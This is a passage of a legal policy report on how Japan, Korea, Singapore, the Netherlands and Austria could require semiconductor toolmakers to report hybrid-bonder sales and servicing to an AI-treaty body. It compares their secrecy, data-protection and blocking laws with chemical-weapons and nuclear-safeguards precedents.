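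Malaysia has the most direct power over the shipment, because Besi APac has to declare the export to Malaysian customs. In July 2025 the trade ministry used the catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to require permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips, before deciding whether to add them to its control list. It could try the same with bonders, although the government would need a reason to burden a factory it welcomed.

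Once a machine is delivered to Taiwan, the machine, the plant and the engineers are all on Taiwan's territory. Taiwan would still need a statute that covers routine repairs, and it may be unable to join a treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state. A treaty body might then have to rely on whatever information the Dutch toolmaker BESI could collect.

Singapore could supply part of what is missing. The Dutch toolmaker Besi has put its worldwide spare-parts business into one unit there. If the parts leave from a Singapore warehouse, Singapore Customs could use the ordinary export permit to ask which machine a replacement bonding head was for. So Singapore may be better placed than the Netherlands to learn that a Besi bonder in Taiwan is still running.

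It also matters who employs the engineers. A branch is legally part of the company that runs it. If the Taiwan office were a branch of Besi Singapore, its service reports would belong to a Singapore company, and Singapore would not need to rely on a parent company's control over a subsidiary to get them. If an engineer instead flew in from Radfeld, the visit would fall within Austria's draft definition of technical assistance but not its draft treaty clause.

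### Laws that forbid disclosure

China poses the largest problem. ASMPT earned 41% of its 2025 revenue there, and BESI's customers include the Chinese packaging companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. China Daily (2026) reports that Nuctech relied on this law, among other rules, when it refused the Commission.

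China places fewer restrictions on data that moves within a company. Since March 2024 businesses have generally been free to send abroad data from international trade and cross-border manufacturing if it contains no personal information or "important data". Under regulations in force since January 2025, a company need not apply for an "important data" export assessment unless officials have told it that its data is important or have published the category as such. BESI's Chinese subsidiaries can therefore probably send serial numbers and delivery dates to Duiven. Service reports that name engineers contain personal information, but the 2024 rules exempt most companies that send abroad non-sensitive details of fewer than 100,000 people a year.

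Handing the copies to a foreign government is riskier, and two decrees from China's cabinet, the State Council, increased the risk in spring 2026. Articles 13 and 15 of Decree 834, on supply-chain security, restrict supply-chain investigations in China, and RegFollower warns that officials have broad discretion over what counts as a violation. An ASMPT engineer who noted serial numbers in a Chinese plant for a foreign ministry would clearly be in danger. A routine repair log is safer because the engineer has an ordinary business reason to write it.

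Decree 835 targets foreign measures that violate international law and harm Chinese interests, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese authorities can forbid compliance with such a measure and put offenders on a "malicious entity list", and injured parties can sue (China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026)). The two decrees mostly organise and extend tools that China has developed since 2020 (Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026)).

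Within weeks, the Justice Ministry used the decree. On May 15, 2026, it declared the Commission's cross-border investigation of Nuctech improper and banned every organisation and individual from helping to carry it out. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules and the EU's FSR* gives the announcement in English. The Commission had addressed its requests to companies in the EU, so China might treat a Dutch order to BESI the same way if the files were in Leshan, where BESI has a factory. BESI would then have to seek an exemption from the Chinese authorities or risk penalties under one law or the other, the same choice that A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* describes for Nuctech.

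These obstacles would shrink if China joined the treaty. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under the treaties China has concluded, and a reporting duty that China had accepted could hardly violate international law. The obstacles would be most serious if a group of countries began collecting reports without China.

Other places have narrower restrictions:

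- Taiwan's National Security Act has since 2022 made it a crime to disclose trade secrets in core technologies to a foreign country without authorisation, and the government's list includes wafer-level packaging. A serial number is unlikely to qualify, but a service report that records the temperature and pressure settings of a production line might.
- Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who makes a business secret available to a foreign authority. BESI's Swiss company can normally release its own secrets, though not those of a customer with close ties to Switzerland.
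- In Hong Kong, an ordinance on trading interests lets the government forbid companies to produce documents for foreign authorities. It could matter for ASMPT's sales in Taiwan, which go through a Hong Kong company.

### Are the parent's own records enough?

A ministry could avoid many of these conflicts by asking only for the sales and warranty records that the parent company already has. The parent would hand them over in its home country, so nobody would have to search a server in Leshan or question an engineer in Taiwan.

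BESI's annual report offers some support for this. Management reviews bookings and revenue every month with the heads of product groups and production sites. The company also reports more than 150 orders for hybrid bonders from 18 customers since 2021, with 30 of the machines on one customer's production lines. Head office evidently tracks these sales by customer, and the number of machines is small, so the parent's files might well give the buyer, site and delivery date for new hybrid bonders.

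The reply works less well for ASMPT. At the end of 2025, the Cayman parent's own balance sheet showed HK$6.5 billion invested in subsidiaries, but no inventory and no money owed by customers. It is a holding company, and the sales contracts are presumably with its subsidiaries. Staff at the Singapore head office may be able to open those contracts on a shared system, but an order limited to the parent's own records would invite a dispute over whether the contracts are the parent's records or the subsidiaries'.

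Warranty files also go out of date, because cover commonly ends after a year or two. Until then, they often record when the customer accepted the installed machine, since that is when many warranties start, and each claim shows that the machine is in use. BESI still earns money from older machines, since spare parts and services brought in 15% of its 2025 revenue, but those invoices may be held by the spare-parts unit in Singapore or a local sales company.

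## Can a government pass company reports to a treaty body?

None of the five governments could today safely send a treaty body full records on every bonder, even if it had collected them lawfully. Officials in each country must keep company information secret unless a rule lets them disclose it, and the existing exceptions are mostly for other purposes, such as prosecuting smugglers or screening foreign investors. Austria comes closest, because its Foreign Trade Act lets the minister send some export data to international organisations.

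A power to collect information doesn't include a power to share it. In *Ingenious Media* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a senior tax official had broken a duty of confidentiality by talking to two journalists, off the record, about a promoter of film investment schemes. The court's reason was that officials who obtain confidential information under a legal power generally may not use it for other purposes. Austria's chemical-weapons rules, in JUSLINE's *§ 47 AußWG 2011 Nationale Behörde* (2011), list collecting the data and declaring it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as separate tasks of the minister.

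### Singapore needs consent, possibly the customer's

Singapore has the strictest rule of the five countries on sharing company reports. Section 12 of its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, bars anyone from publishing information that a company gave under that part of the Act, or disclosing it to "any other person", without written consent. An official who breaks this rule faces up to 12 months in prison, twice the maximum for a company that refuses to provide the information.

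There are two exceptions. Customs may disclose information when an investigation or prosecution under Singapore law requires it. It may also help a foreign government authority investigate or prosecute an offence abroad, on these conditions:

- The offence must involve strategic goods, their technology, or something usable for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them.
- The disclosure must be unlikely to harm Singapore's sovereignty, security or other essential interests.
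- The foreign authority must use the information only for that case and accept any limits the minister sets.
- The minister can add further conditions by regulation.

Neither exception would cover monthly declarations to a treaty body, because the body is not a foreign government authority and the declarations are not part of a prosecution. The second exception might help if, for example, eight bonders disappeared from a plant in another country. That country's prosecutors could then ask Singapore for ASMPT's file, provided that hiding the machines was a crime in their country. Even then, the bonders would normally have to be strategic goods, which they probably aren't.

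Consent can be hard to get because it must come from the person with "control, management or superintendence" of the thing the information concerns. While a bonder is in ASMPT's warehouse, that person is ASMPT. Once the machine is on a customer's production line, that person is more likely the customer, so ASMPT might be unable to release information from its own sales file without the customer's consent.

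Section 12 protects only what companies provide under sections 10 and 11 of the same Act. It wouldn't cover most of the information Customs would have on unlisted bonders, because Customs would collect that under the ordinary import and export law. Customs still couldn't forward the files freely, because Singapore's courts would probably follow the principle in *Ingenious Media*. But the import and export law exists to register and control trade, and a treaty declaration about traded machines fits that purpose better than it fits either exception in section 12.

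### Japan's sharing clause is for investment screening

Article 69-4 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (Japanese Law Translation version) lets the finance minister and the minister responsible for an industry give information to foreign authorities that do equivalent investment screening. It doesn't cover exports, but would be a good model for a treaty clause if it did. The ministers must first confirm that the foreign authority can provide similar information in return, that its country's law protects secrets to the same standard as Japan's, and that it will use the information only for its own screening duties. Foreign courts may not use the information in criminal cases without Japan's consent, which Japan must refuse if, for example, the offence is political.

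The Act has no equivalent clause for export control. The Diet's 2026 amendment concerns foreign investment, so it probably didn't add one. Disco could argue that the Diet knew how to authorise sharing and chose not to for export files. METI could answer that governments in the export-control regimes already tell one another about permits they have refused, and that Japan takes part without relying on Article 69-4. This shows that some sharing is lawful, but the argument may not extend to a register, which would cover all of Disco's ordinary customers rather than the single worrying deal in a refusal notice.

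Article 100 of the National Public Service Act forbids officials to reveal secrets they learn at work. An official who sends a file on a minister's lawful instructions isn't leaking it, so whether the secrecy rule blocks the transfer depends on whether the minister may order it. Article 69-3 of the trade act doesn't settle that, because it covers only exchanges within the Japanese government. It lets METI ask the foreign ministry for information and lets the foreign minister advise METI on what a treaty requires.

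### Austria can share permit data, but perhaps not treaty reports

Section 70 of Austria's Foreign Trade Act (JUSLINE, *§ 70 AußWG 2011 Internationaler Datenverkehr*, 2011) lets the minister send data to other states and international organisations only if Austria's international obligations under section 4 require it or it is necessary for disarmament or arms control. The data must either come from procedures and decisions that grant or refuse a permit or ban a transaction, or concern suspicions that goods could reach somebody who would misuse them.

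Austria therefore has a clause for making EV Group report under a treaty (section 19(2)) and another for sending data to a treaty body (section 70), but section 70 may not cover every report made under section 19(2). EV Group would be reporting bonders that need no permit. If the ministry simply confirmed a report and let the machine ship, there would be no permit decision or suspicion to bring the report clearly under section 70. Both clauses also depend on whether section 4 covers a new AI treaty.

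The February draft of the Security Export Act, published by Parlament Österreich, would partly close this gap. Draft section 70b lists international organisations as possible recipients of personal data and doesn't require a permit decision. The transfer would have to be necessary to meet Austria's legal or international obligations and comply with data-protection law, including section 59 of the Data Protection Act. Some of the exceptions in JUSLINE's *Art. 2 § 59 DSG Datenübermittlung an Drittländer oder internationale Organisationen* apply only to individual cases, so they suit a file on one suspicious buyer better than a monthly register.

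Citing data-protection law may also not be enough. In comments to the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft, Energie und Tourismus, the Federal Chancellery's constitutional lawyers criticised another part of the draft for citing a data-protection clause as its authority for using criminal records. That clause requires a legal basis but doesn't supply one. A treaty law should therefore name the reports, the recipient and the purpose itself. Under the act in force, the data must also go through the foreign minister if the transfer raises questions of international law or foreign policy, according to JUSLINE's *§ 71 AußWG 2011 Allgemeine Bestimmungen für den internationalen Datenverkehr* (2011).

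### Dutch and Korean secrecy rules

The Netherlands has a flexible general rule in Article 2:5 of the General Administrative Law Act, which requires officials to keep confidential information secret unless a statute obliges them to disclose it or their task makes disclosure necessary. If the Netherlands had joined an AI treaty and the trade minister had to prepare its declarations, the minister could argue that this task made it necessary to send BESI's records. Without a treaty, that argument would be weak.

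Customs files are the main Dutch source on unlisted bonders, and the rule for sharing them is tighter. Under Article 12 of the Union Customs Code, customs officers may not disclose confidential information without the permission of whoever supplied it, unless the law obliges or authorises them to. They may also share it with authorities in non-EU countries for customs cooperation under an international agreement or EU trade legislation. A treaty body checking AI chip production isn't engaged in customs cooperation, so the treaty or a new law would have to authorise the disclosure. Austrian customs officers must follow the same article.

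Article 4 of Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Investigations forbids agencies from using what they learn in an investigation for another purpose, or giving it to anyone else, unless another statute allows this. Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act also forbids export-control officials from disclosing a company's business secrets without its consent. If MOTIR obtained a list of Hanmi's bonders at SK Hynix to check access to protected zones, it could not put that list in a treaty declaration.

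A treaty might itself provide the missing authority, because the Korean constitution gives properly concluded treaties the same force as domestic law. Hanmi would have little ground to object if the treaty specified which records Korea had to send. If the treaty only required "appropriate information", Hanmi could argue that Korea could comply without naming Hanmi's customers.

### Customers, processes and engineers

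A service report can contain the customer's name, its production-line settings and the engineer's name. Different laws protect each of these, and a treaty body doesn't need them all.

The customer's identity matters most for verification, since a machine with no known owner or site is hard to inspect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only people, so it doesn't cover the customer's name when the customer is a company, as it usually is. Customers of the Dutch toolmaker BESI therefore have to rely on contracts and official secrecy to keep their names confidential. But Austria's draft lists company names and addresses among the "personal data" of legal persons. If Austria sent a treaty body the name of EV Group's customer, it would have to tell the customer and let it comment. The ministry could delay the notice for as long as giving it would endanger the purpose of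 the transfer, which might be long enough for an inspection.

Process details deserve the most protection. Since 2020 Korea's industrial technology protection act has barred public bodies from disclosing information on national core technologies unless disclosure is unlikely to harm national security or the economy. Even then, they must consult the parties concerned and get the minister's consent. A repair log that gave the temperature and pressure at which SK Hynix bonds its memory could fall under that rule. In the EU, trade-secret law is less of an obstacle, because it doesn't prevent disclosures that another law requires or allows. A treaty could avoid most of the problem by not requiring service reports to describe the work, since the serial number, site and date already show that somebody is maintaining the machine.

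The engineer's name is personal data everywhere, but the rules on sending it abroad vary:

- **EU:** The GDPR allows transfers to an international organisation if the European Commission has found its data protection adequate, if a binding agreement contains suitable safeguards, or in some narrower cases. The Commission made its first such finding for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, in July 2025.
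- **Korea:** The Personal Information Protection Act lets public bodies give personal data to an international organisation when a treaty makes this necessary, unless it would unfairly harm someone's interests. Korea thus has a clearer rule for sending an engineer's name than for sending a list of bonders.
- **Japan:** Public bodies may generally pass on personal data for a new purpose only if a law provides for it or one of several exceptions applies. Extra rules cover recipients abroad.
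- **Singapore:** The main data-protection act doesn't bind public agencies, so Customs would have to look to its other secrecy duties.

The treaty body could do without the name in routine reports and ask for it only if it suspected that a visit had never happened.

### Full records, totals or a government's word

In the earlier example of a memory plant with eight bonders unaccounted for, full records would give inspectors the eight serial numbers, each machine's last known site and perhaps the date of a recent repair. The inspectors could then go to a building and look for a particular machine.

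Totals without customer names would reveal less. If the toolmakers' governments reported 68 working bonders in a country and its plants declared 60, the treaty body would know that eight were missing but not which plant to inspect. Totals can also match while a plant is hiding tools. If it hid eight new bonders and declared eight used ones bought from a maker outside the scheme, the declared total would still be 68, and only the serial numbers would show the substitution.

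Austrian law already treats totals more leniently. Under section 70, the ministry can send an overview without being certain that the recipient will keep personal data confidential, but it needs that certainty to send more. The nuclear counterpart that JUSLINE reproduces has the same rule. JUSLINE's *§ 76 AußWG 2011 Kontrollbestimmungen* (2011) contains another model, for goods under EU trade restrictions. It lets the minister tell the affected countries the quantities and prices of imports and exports, without mentioning buyers.

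But totals don't hide much when one company dominates a country's output. A Dutch figure for hybrid bonders would in practice be BESI's figure, and a total covering only Hanmi and Hanwha would let each work out the other's sales. Reuters reported in January 2025 that the Dutch government had left most of ASML's sales to China out of its published dual-use export data. A treaty body could reduce this problem by keeping the totals confidential, but the government would still be disclosing one company's business to that body.

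The least intrusive option is for a government to state that it has compared the toolmaker's files with the plants' declarations and found no discrepancy. The treaty body could not check this, though the government would take a risk by lying. A Dutch statement about BESI's machines in Korea would carry some weight, because the Netherlands has little reason to hide a Korean production line, but a Korean statement about Korean plants would carry less. Secrecy law also makes it easier for a government to report that it found no discrepancy than to report one at a named plant, because naming the plant would disclose one of the toolmaker's customers.

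The table shows what each government could send if a treaty body asked before the country had joined a treaty or changed its law.

| Country | Full records | Totals without customer names | Statement that the files match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No clear authority for export files | Probably, if they don't expose Disco's sales | Yes |
| Korea | Generally only with the company's consent | Probably, if nobody can work out one company's sales | Yes |
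| Singapore | With written consent; authority over ordinary trade files is unclear | Arguable, because ASMPT may dominate the total | Yes |
| Netherlands | Generally only with the company's consent | Arguable, because BESI dominates the total | Yes |
| Austria | Some permit and suspicion data, if needed for arms control | The same data, with fewer safeguards | Yes |

Governments could also answer specific questions without handing over files. The treaty body could send the Netherlands the serial numbers of the BESI bonders that a plant had declared, and ask how many other working machines BESI had on record there. An answer of "eight" would reveal the discrepancy without disclosing BESI's other customers, prices or repairs. In Singapore, section 12 could forbid disclosing even that one number. Once the Netherlands had joined a treaty, a minister could defend such an answer as necessary under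 the Dutch rule more easily than a transfer of BESI's whole customer list.

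## What laws did these countries pass for chemical and nuclear declarations?

All five countries already make private companies report regularly so that their governments can file declarations with international bodies under two treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans chemical weapons and requires governments to declare what civilian industry does with certain chemicals. The Additional Protocol, which a country adds to its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), requires governments to report nuclear work that the older inspections missed, including exports of listed equipment.

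To carry out these treaties, national laws had to require companies to report on an ongoing basis, give foreign inspectors a right of entry, and let officials pass on company data. Existing trade laws mostly do none of this for bonders. The treaties are a less helpful precedent for tracking a machine after its sale, which neither tries to do.

### What the two treaties require

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. It also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals. For the second and third schedules, each government files a forecast at least 60 days before the year begins and a report within 90 days after it ends. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can then inspect declared plants. Article VII requires each state to pass the necessary laws, including criminal penalties,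 and to name a national authority.

The IAEA's member states drew up the model Additional Protocol in 1997, after inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Two of its duties resemble toolmaker reporting. Governments must declare where companies make certain components, such as rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Governments must also report each export of listed equipment within 60 days of the end of the quarter, giving the export date and the equipment's identity, quantity and intended location. The IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm the details.

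Both treaties protect business secrets. The OPCW must classify sensitive information and show it only to staff who need it, and the IAEA must have a strict system for protecting commercial and industrial secrets. A country can also ask the IAEA to limit what inspectors see during a visit, for example by covering equipment.

### Five countries' laws compared

The treaties set much of what companies must report, so the national laws are similar. Chemical companies generally file yearly forecasts and returns. Nuclear operators, some component makers and exporters of listed equipment supply the data for the Protocol. All five countries admit the inspectors, and a national official normally accompanies them.

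| Country | Chemical-weapons law, and time from signature | Nuclear safeguards law, and time from signing the Protocol to its entry into force | Secrecy | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Act on chemical weapons and specific chemicals, April 1995; 2 years 3 months | Reactor regulation act of 1957, amended in 1999; 1 year | Officials' general duty of secrecy | Fines for missed reports; up to life in prison for using chemical weapons |
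| Korea | Act on chemical weapons and specific chemicals, August 1996; 3 years 7 months | Atomic Energy Act, since replaced in this field by the Nuclear Safety Act of 2011; 4 years 8 months | Officials' general duty of secrecy | Fines for missed reports; prison for making chemical weapons |
| Netherlands | Chemical weapons implementing act, June 1995; 2 years 5 months | Nuclear Energy Act of 1963, alongside Euratom rules; 5 years 7 months | General rule, with an exception where an official's task requires disclosure | Breaches of the chemical act are economic offences, punishable by fines or prison |
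| Singapore | Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000; about 7 years | Radiation Protection Act 2007; 2 years 6 months | Official secrecy rules | Fines or prison for missed reports; up to life in prison for chemical weapons |
| Austria | Separate act of 1997, now part of the trade act; about 4 years | Safeguards act of 2013, which replaced one from 1991; 5 years 7 months | Use limited to enforcing the acts and criminal law | €40,000 or six weeks' detention for deliberately missed reports |

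In four of the five countries, the same agency handles export controls and chemical declarations: METI in Japan, MOTIR in Korea, Singapore Customs, and the economics ministry in Austria. These agencies already know how to turn company filings into a national declaration.

The intervals in the table can mislead because the Convention took effect only in April 1997, so legislatures that finished in 1995 or 1996 were early. Japan's act appeared sixteen days after the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. The attack gave the Diet a reason to hurry that was unrelated to treaty deadlines. Singapore joined the Convention in 1997 and passed its act three years later.

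Austria and the Netherlands signed a joint Protocol with eleven other EU countries and Euratom, the European nuclear-energy community. It took effect for all of them on the same day in April 2004, once every party had told the IAEA it was ready, so the nuclear interval for both countries reflects how long the slowest party took. A mixed EU agreement on AI could be delayed in the same way.

The duty to report is useful even before anyone inspects. In 2004, while preparing South Korea's first declaration under the Protocol, the government had to ask laboratories what they had been doing. It learned that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers four years earlier. No inspector had found the experiment, and the government told the IAEA about it that August.

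### Austria's chemical chapter

Austria's chemical-weapons duties are now in its Foreign Trade Act but began in a separate law. Bundesministerium für wirtschaftliche Angelegenheiten's *Chemiewaffenkonvention; Durchführungsgesetz; Aussendung; Begutachtung* (1994) circulated a draft in October 1994 and gave other ministries, business groups and unions six weeks to comment. Under the draft, an advisory board that included the industry association and the trade union federation would have seen every company report. Board members would have had to keep the contents secret, but a chemical company might still have worried about how many people would see its reports.

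The Foreign Trade Act 2005 replaced the 1997 law on October 1, 2005, according to JUSLINE's *§ 46 AussHG In-Kraft-Treten und Übergangsbestimmungen* (2005). The government said it merged the trade law and the chemical law because amending them separately would have made both very hard to follow (Parlament Österreich, *798 der Beilagen XXII. GP*). The 2011 act kept the merged structure, and so does Parlament Österreich's draft of the Security Export Act.

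Sections 41 to 48 of the act contain the bans, permits and reporting duties, and make the economics minister the national authority. Section 44, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 44 AußWG 2011 Meldepflichten* (2011), sets out the reporting duty. A company that makes, acquires, stores or passes on a chemical in the second or third schedule must report at least 20 days before it starts or expects to reach the quantity threshold. It must then file forecasts and returns until it reports that it has stopped, even if its quantities fall, so the ministry can tell a company that has stopped from one that has missed a return. For other organic chemicals, a company must report only production. For riot-control and incapacitating substances, which are also outside the schedules, it must report making, acquiring, storing or passing them on.

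The details are in a regulation, JUSLINE's *§ 14 1. AußWV 2011 2 Meldepflichten* (2011). Forecasts are due by September 30 and returns by March 1, which leaves the ministry about a month before each treaty deadline. Every report must identify the production sites, the chemical and its concentration, the production capacity, and whether a plant makes only that chemical or several. For scheduled chemicals, the return must also include:

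- the total quantities the company developed, made and traded or used;
- purchases from abroad, by country of origin, manufacturer, sender and purpose;
- deliveries abroad, by country, end user and purpose;
- stocks at each of the company's sites at the start and end of the year.

Officials can use these figures to check whether opening stock plus production and purchases, minus use and sales, equals closing stock. The return also covers deliveries to other EU countries, which fall outside the act's general trade-reporting power.

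JUSLINE's *§ 66 AußWG 2011 Besondere Bestimmungen für Überprüfungen gemäß der CWK* (2011) sets out Austria's rules for OPCW inspections. It gives the inspectors the powers that the minister's own officials have under section 63, and requires a ministry official to be present throughout. Reusing these powers kept section 66 short, but this approach can bring in unsuitable rules. Section 63 normally requires a week's notice, whereas the Convention allows the OPCW to give as little as 48 hours for some plants. Section 66 requires the minister to ensure that inspections follow the Convention, so the shorter period should prevail, but a plant owner could still dispute the notice period at an awkward moment.

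A company that deliberately fails to report faces up to six weeks' detention or a fine of up to €40,000, according to JUSLINE's *§ 87 AußWG 2011 Verwaltungsstrafbestimmungen* (2011). The maximum fine for negligence is €25,000. The 1994 draft proposed a maximum of 500,000 schillings (about €36,000), slightly below today's €40,000. The same €40,000 maximum applies to reports that the minister requires under the general treaty clause in section 19(2). Courts try the more serious offences. Handling the most dangerous chemicals without a permit can bring three years in prison, or five if the offender does it as a business or uses forged documents, according to JUSLINE's *§ 81 AußWG 2011 Gerichtlich strafbare Handlungen im Zusammenhang mit Chemikalien* (2011).

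Companies filed few reports when the laws merged. In 2005 the ministry was handling about 80 a year under the trade and chemical laws together, compared with 2,500 permit applications.

### Austria's separate nuclear law

Austria has a separate law for nuclear safeguards, in force since March 2013. RIS, the official legal database, reproduces it as it stood in December 2016 in *Sicherheitskontrollgesetz 2013* (2013). The law opens with a constitutional provision, which needs a two-thirds majority in the National Council. The provision makes the subject a federal matter even where the constitution would otherwise assign it differently, and lets federal authorities administer it directly. The 2005 trade act needed no such provision for its chemical chapter because its drafters could rely on existing federal powers over foreign trade, industry, agricultural chemicals and military affairs.

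Section 5 creates several separate duties:

| Who reports | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on the nuclear fuel cycle without nuclear material | Description and location of the work | Within 90 days of starting, then by March 1 each year |
| Companies doing listed manufacturing, such as making centrifuge parts | Scale and exact location | Within 90 days of starting, then by March 1 each year |
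| Owners or operators of nuclear facilities | A site plan, and each building's use and contents | Within 60 days of a request, then by March 1 each year |
| Exporters of listed equipment | Identity, quantity, intended place of use and date | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| Importers of listed equipment | The same | The same |

Austria's duty to report nuclear exports is its closest existing model for a bonder report. It applies whether or not the ministry has doubts about the customer, and it covers deliveries to other EU countries. An Austrian company would have to report sending listed nuclear equipment to Dresden, while EV Group can send a bonder there without reporting it. The precedent also weakens the objection that making Austrian companies report sales within the EU must conflict with free movement, although nuclear goods are covered by their own European treaty.

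Austrian law requires importers to report every quarter, whereas the Protocol requires an importing country to confirm a delivery only when the IAEA asks. The ministry therefore already has the information if the IAEA requests it.

Section 21(8) also lets the minister order all or particular companies in Austria that hold goods covered by the act to report what they received, stored and sent out over a given period, even if the goods never crossed a border. Applied to bonders, this duty would reveal domestic deliveries and provide something close to a list of installed tools, but the reports would come from the plants that own the machines.

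Section 5(9) also requires officials to keep the reports confidential and use them only to enforce the act and criminal law, including the law on tax and customs crimes. The same subsection allows the ministry to pass their contents to the IAEA and EU bodies. The trade act has no equally clear provision for passing on reports about unlisted bonders.

IAEA inspectors have the same powers as ministry officials and are expressly exempt from the week's notice. They may visit facilities still under construction, component makers and the locations that importers report. An official must accompany them, and the inspection must protect trade secrets and disrupt the business as little as possible. Companies must keep the underlying records for at least five years. The fines are the same as in the chemical chapter.

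### Singapore's path from treaty to form

Treaties don't bind companies in Singapore until Parliament passes a law to implement them. Parliament did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention with a stand-alone statute, the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Singapore would have to declare a factory in Jurong that used three tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. Thiodiglycol is a solvent, but it can be made into mustard gas in one step, so the Convention lists it in Schedule 2. The Verification Annex requires a government to declare any plant site that made, processed or consumed more than one tonne of it in any of the previous three years, or expects to next year. The government must also declare national totals, with imports and exports broken down by country.

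The Chemical Weapons Convention places the duty to make declarations on Singapore as a state, and the Act extends that duty to factories. The Act sets up a licensing system for scheduled chemicals, lets the authorities obtain the information they need for declarations, and admits OPCW inspectors. Regulations under the Act set out the detailed licensing rules. The National Authority (Chemical Weapons Convention), a unit of Singapore Customs, issues the licences and collects the declarations.

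The factory's annual form has to supply the information Singapore must declare under the treaty. It must state the site's address, the chemical's registry number (111-48-8), the quantities used, bought, imported and exported, and the purpose. A second declaration gives the plan for the coming year. The National Authority adds the factory's imports to those of other companies to produce the national total, lists the plant site separately, and sends both to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW may later choose the site for an inspection and compare the form with the factory's stock records.

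Reporting relies heavily on the licence, because it lets the authority see which companies should be sending forms and notice when one is missing. Singapore has no comparable licence for bonders, only the general permits for imports and exports.

Singapore, which has no nuclear power plants, instead put the safeguards rules for the Additional Protocol into a general radiation law, the Radiation Protection Act 2007, before the Protocol took effect in March 2008.

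### Where the comparison with bonders breaks down

Thiodiglycol has the same registry number whoever makes it, so a list written in 1993 still describes it. Bonders, however, are described by how accurately they place chips or how many they stack, and manufacturers improve both with each model. Treaty lists can change slowly. The Convention's members first added chemicals to its schedules in 2019, after Russian agents had used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, and the change took effect in 2020. The Additional Protocol is formally more flexible, because the IAEA's board can amend its equipment lists and the amendments take effect after four months.

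The Protocol's equipment list also avoids the hardest problem with bonders, which is that they make memory both for AI and for other uses. The list covers items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as centrifuges. A bonder is more like a flow-forming machine, which shapes metal into tubes and can make either centrifuge rotors or parts for ordinary industry. Many countries control exports of flow-forming machines, but the Protocol doesn't require anyone to report those exports to the IAEA. The Protocol is therefore good evidence that governments will share data on specialised equipment, but much weaker evidence that they will share it on general factory tools.

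Its rule for rotor tubes fits better. A company that makes them must declare its factory and the scale of its work even if it exports nothing. A treaty could require the same of bonder makers, so that those enforcing it would at least know where the machines come from.

Companies also declare chemicals as totals, such as ten tonnes bought, without having to trace each drum. The OPCW has long found that the exporter's and importer's figures for the same trade often disagree, partly because countries count mixtures, thresholds and year-end shipments differently. Reporting tools by serial number would avoid some of that confusion.

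| Record | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Export shipment | Yearly totals for scheduled chemicals, by country | Each export of listed equipment, every quarter |
| Home sale | Not individually; some sales show up in plants' production and consumption figures | No duty to report individual sales |
| Installed-tool list | No list of individual machines, though declarations describe plants | Descriptions of buildings on nuclear sites, but no register of commercial machines |
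| Service visit | None | None |

Under both treaties, whoever holds the goods after delivery reports on them. For example, an ink factory reports its own thiodiglycol, and a nuclear operator describes its own buildings. The supplier's duty ends with the sale or export. A list of installed tools from Hanmi would differ, because Hanmi would be reporting on machines that belong to SK Hynix. No legislature has had to justify that kind of duty under either treaty.

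Under the older nuclear safeguards agreements that the Protocol supplements, operators account for fuel assemblies one by one, and inspectors check their serial numbers. This shows that item-by-item tracking can work for years across many countries. But fuel assemblies move only among a small number of licensed facilities, and operators must account for every move, whereas a used dicing saw can be sold through a broker to a buyer unknown to any regulator.

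Neither the chemical nor the nuclear treaty requires a supplier to report its engineers' repair visits, and these laws contain no wording on such reports that the five legislatures could copy.

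## What new law would an AI treaty need in each country?

All five countries would need a new act of parliament to carry out an AI treaty that covered the four test records in full. Ministers could set up most of the export reporting under existing trade laws. But they could not order toolmakers to report every machine sold at home or installed years ago, and they would have little authority to send such reports to a treaty body.

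### How a treaty comes to bind a toolmaker

Whether a treaty binds Disco or Hanmi directly depends on the country's constitution and the treaty's wording. A clause such as "each party shall require toolmakers to report" obliges governments to make a law, and companies have no duty to report until that law exists. A clause such as "every toolmaker shall report each sale within 30 days" could bind companies directly in some countries, though not in Singapore.

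Singapore's government can join a treaty without Parliament's consent, but it needs legislation to make companies comply, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Ch. 05 Singapore and International Law*. The ministry leading the negotiations usually consults other agencies first, and the Attorney-General's office advises on what legislation the treaty will need, according to Tan, Lim and Lewis (2016) in *The Effect of Treaties in Singapore's Domestic Law*. They write that ministries can then give the treaty's own text the force of law, write its substance into a new or existing act, or use regulations, which suit technical detail and urgent cases.

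Singapore's Parliament can also legislate for a treaty that Singapore has not joined, as it did in 2014 for a copyright treaty that helps blind readers. It could therefore make ASMPT start keeping records while countries were still negotiating an AI treaty.

Japan's Diet must approve any treaty that requires Japan to pass, amend or keep a law, according to the government's August 2026 reply in the Council of Europe's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026). An AI treaty would need the Diet's approval even if METI could carry it out entirely through a Cabinet Order, because Japan would have to keep the trade act the order was based on. Before the Diet votes, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau checks the treaty against existing law, and the Cabinet decides to sign it and later to submit it to the Diet. The government ratifies the treaty after the Diet approves it.

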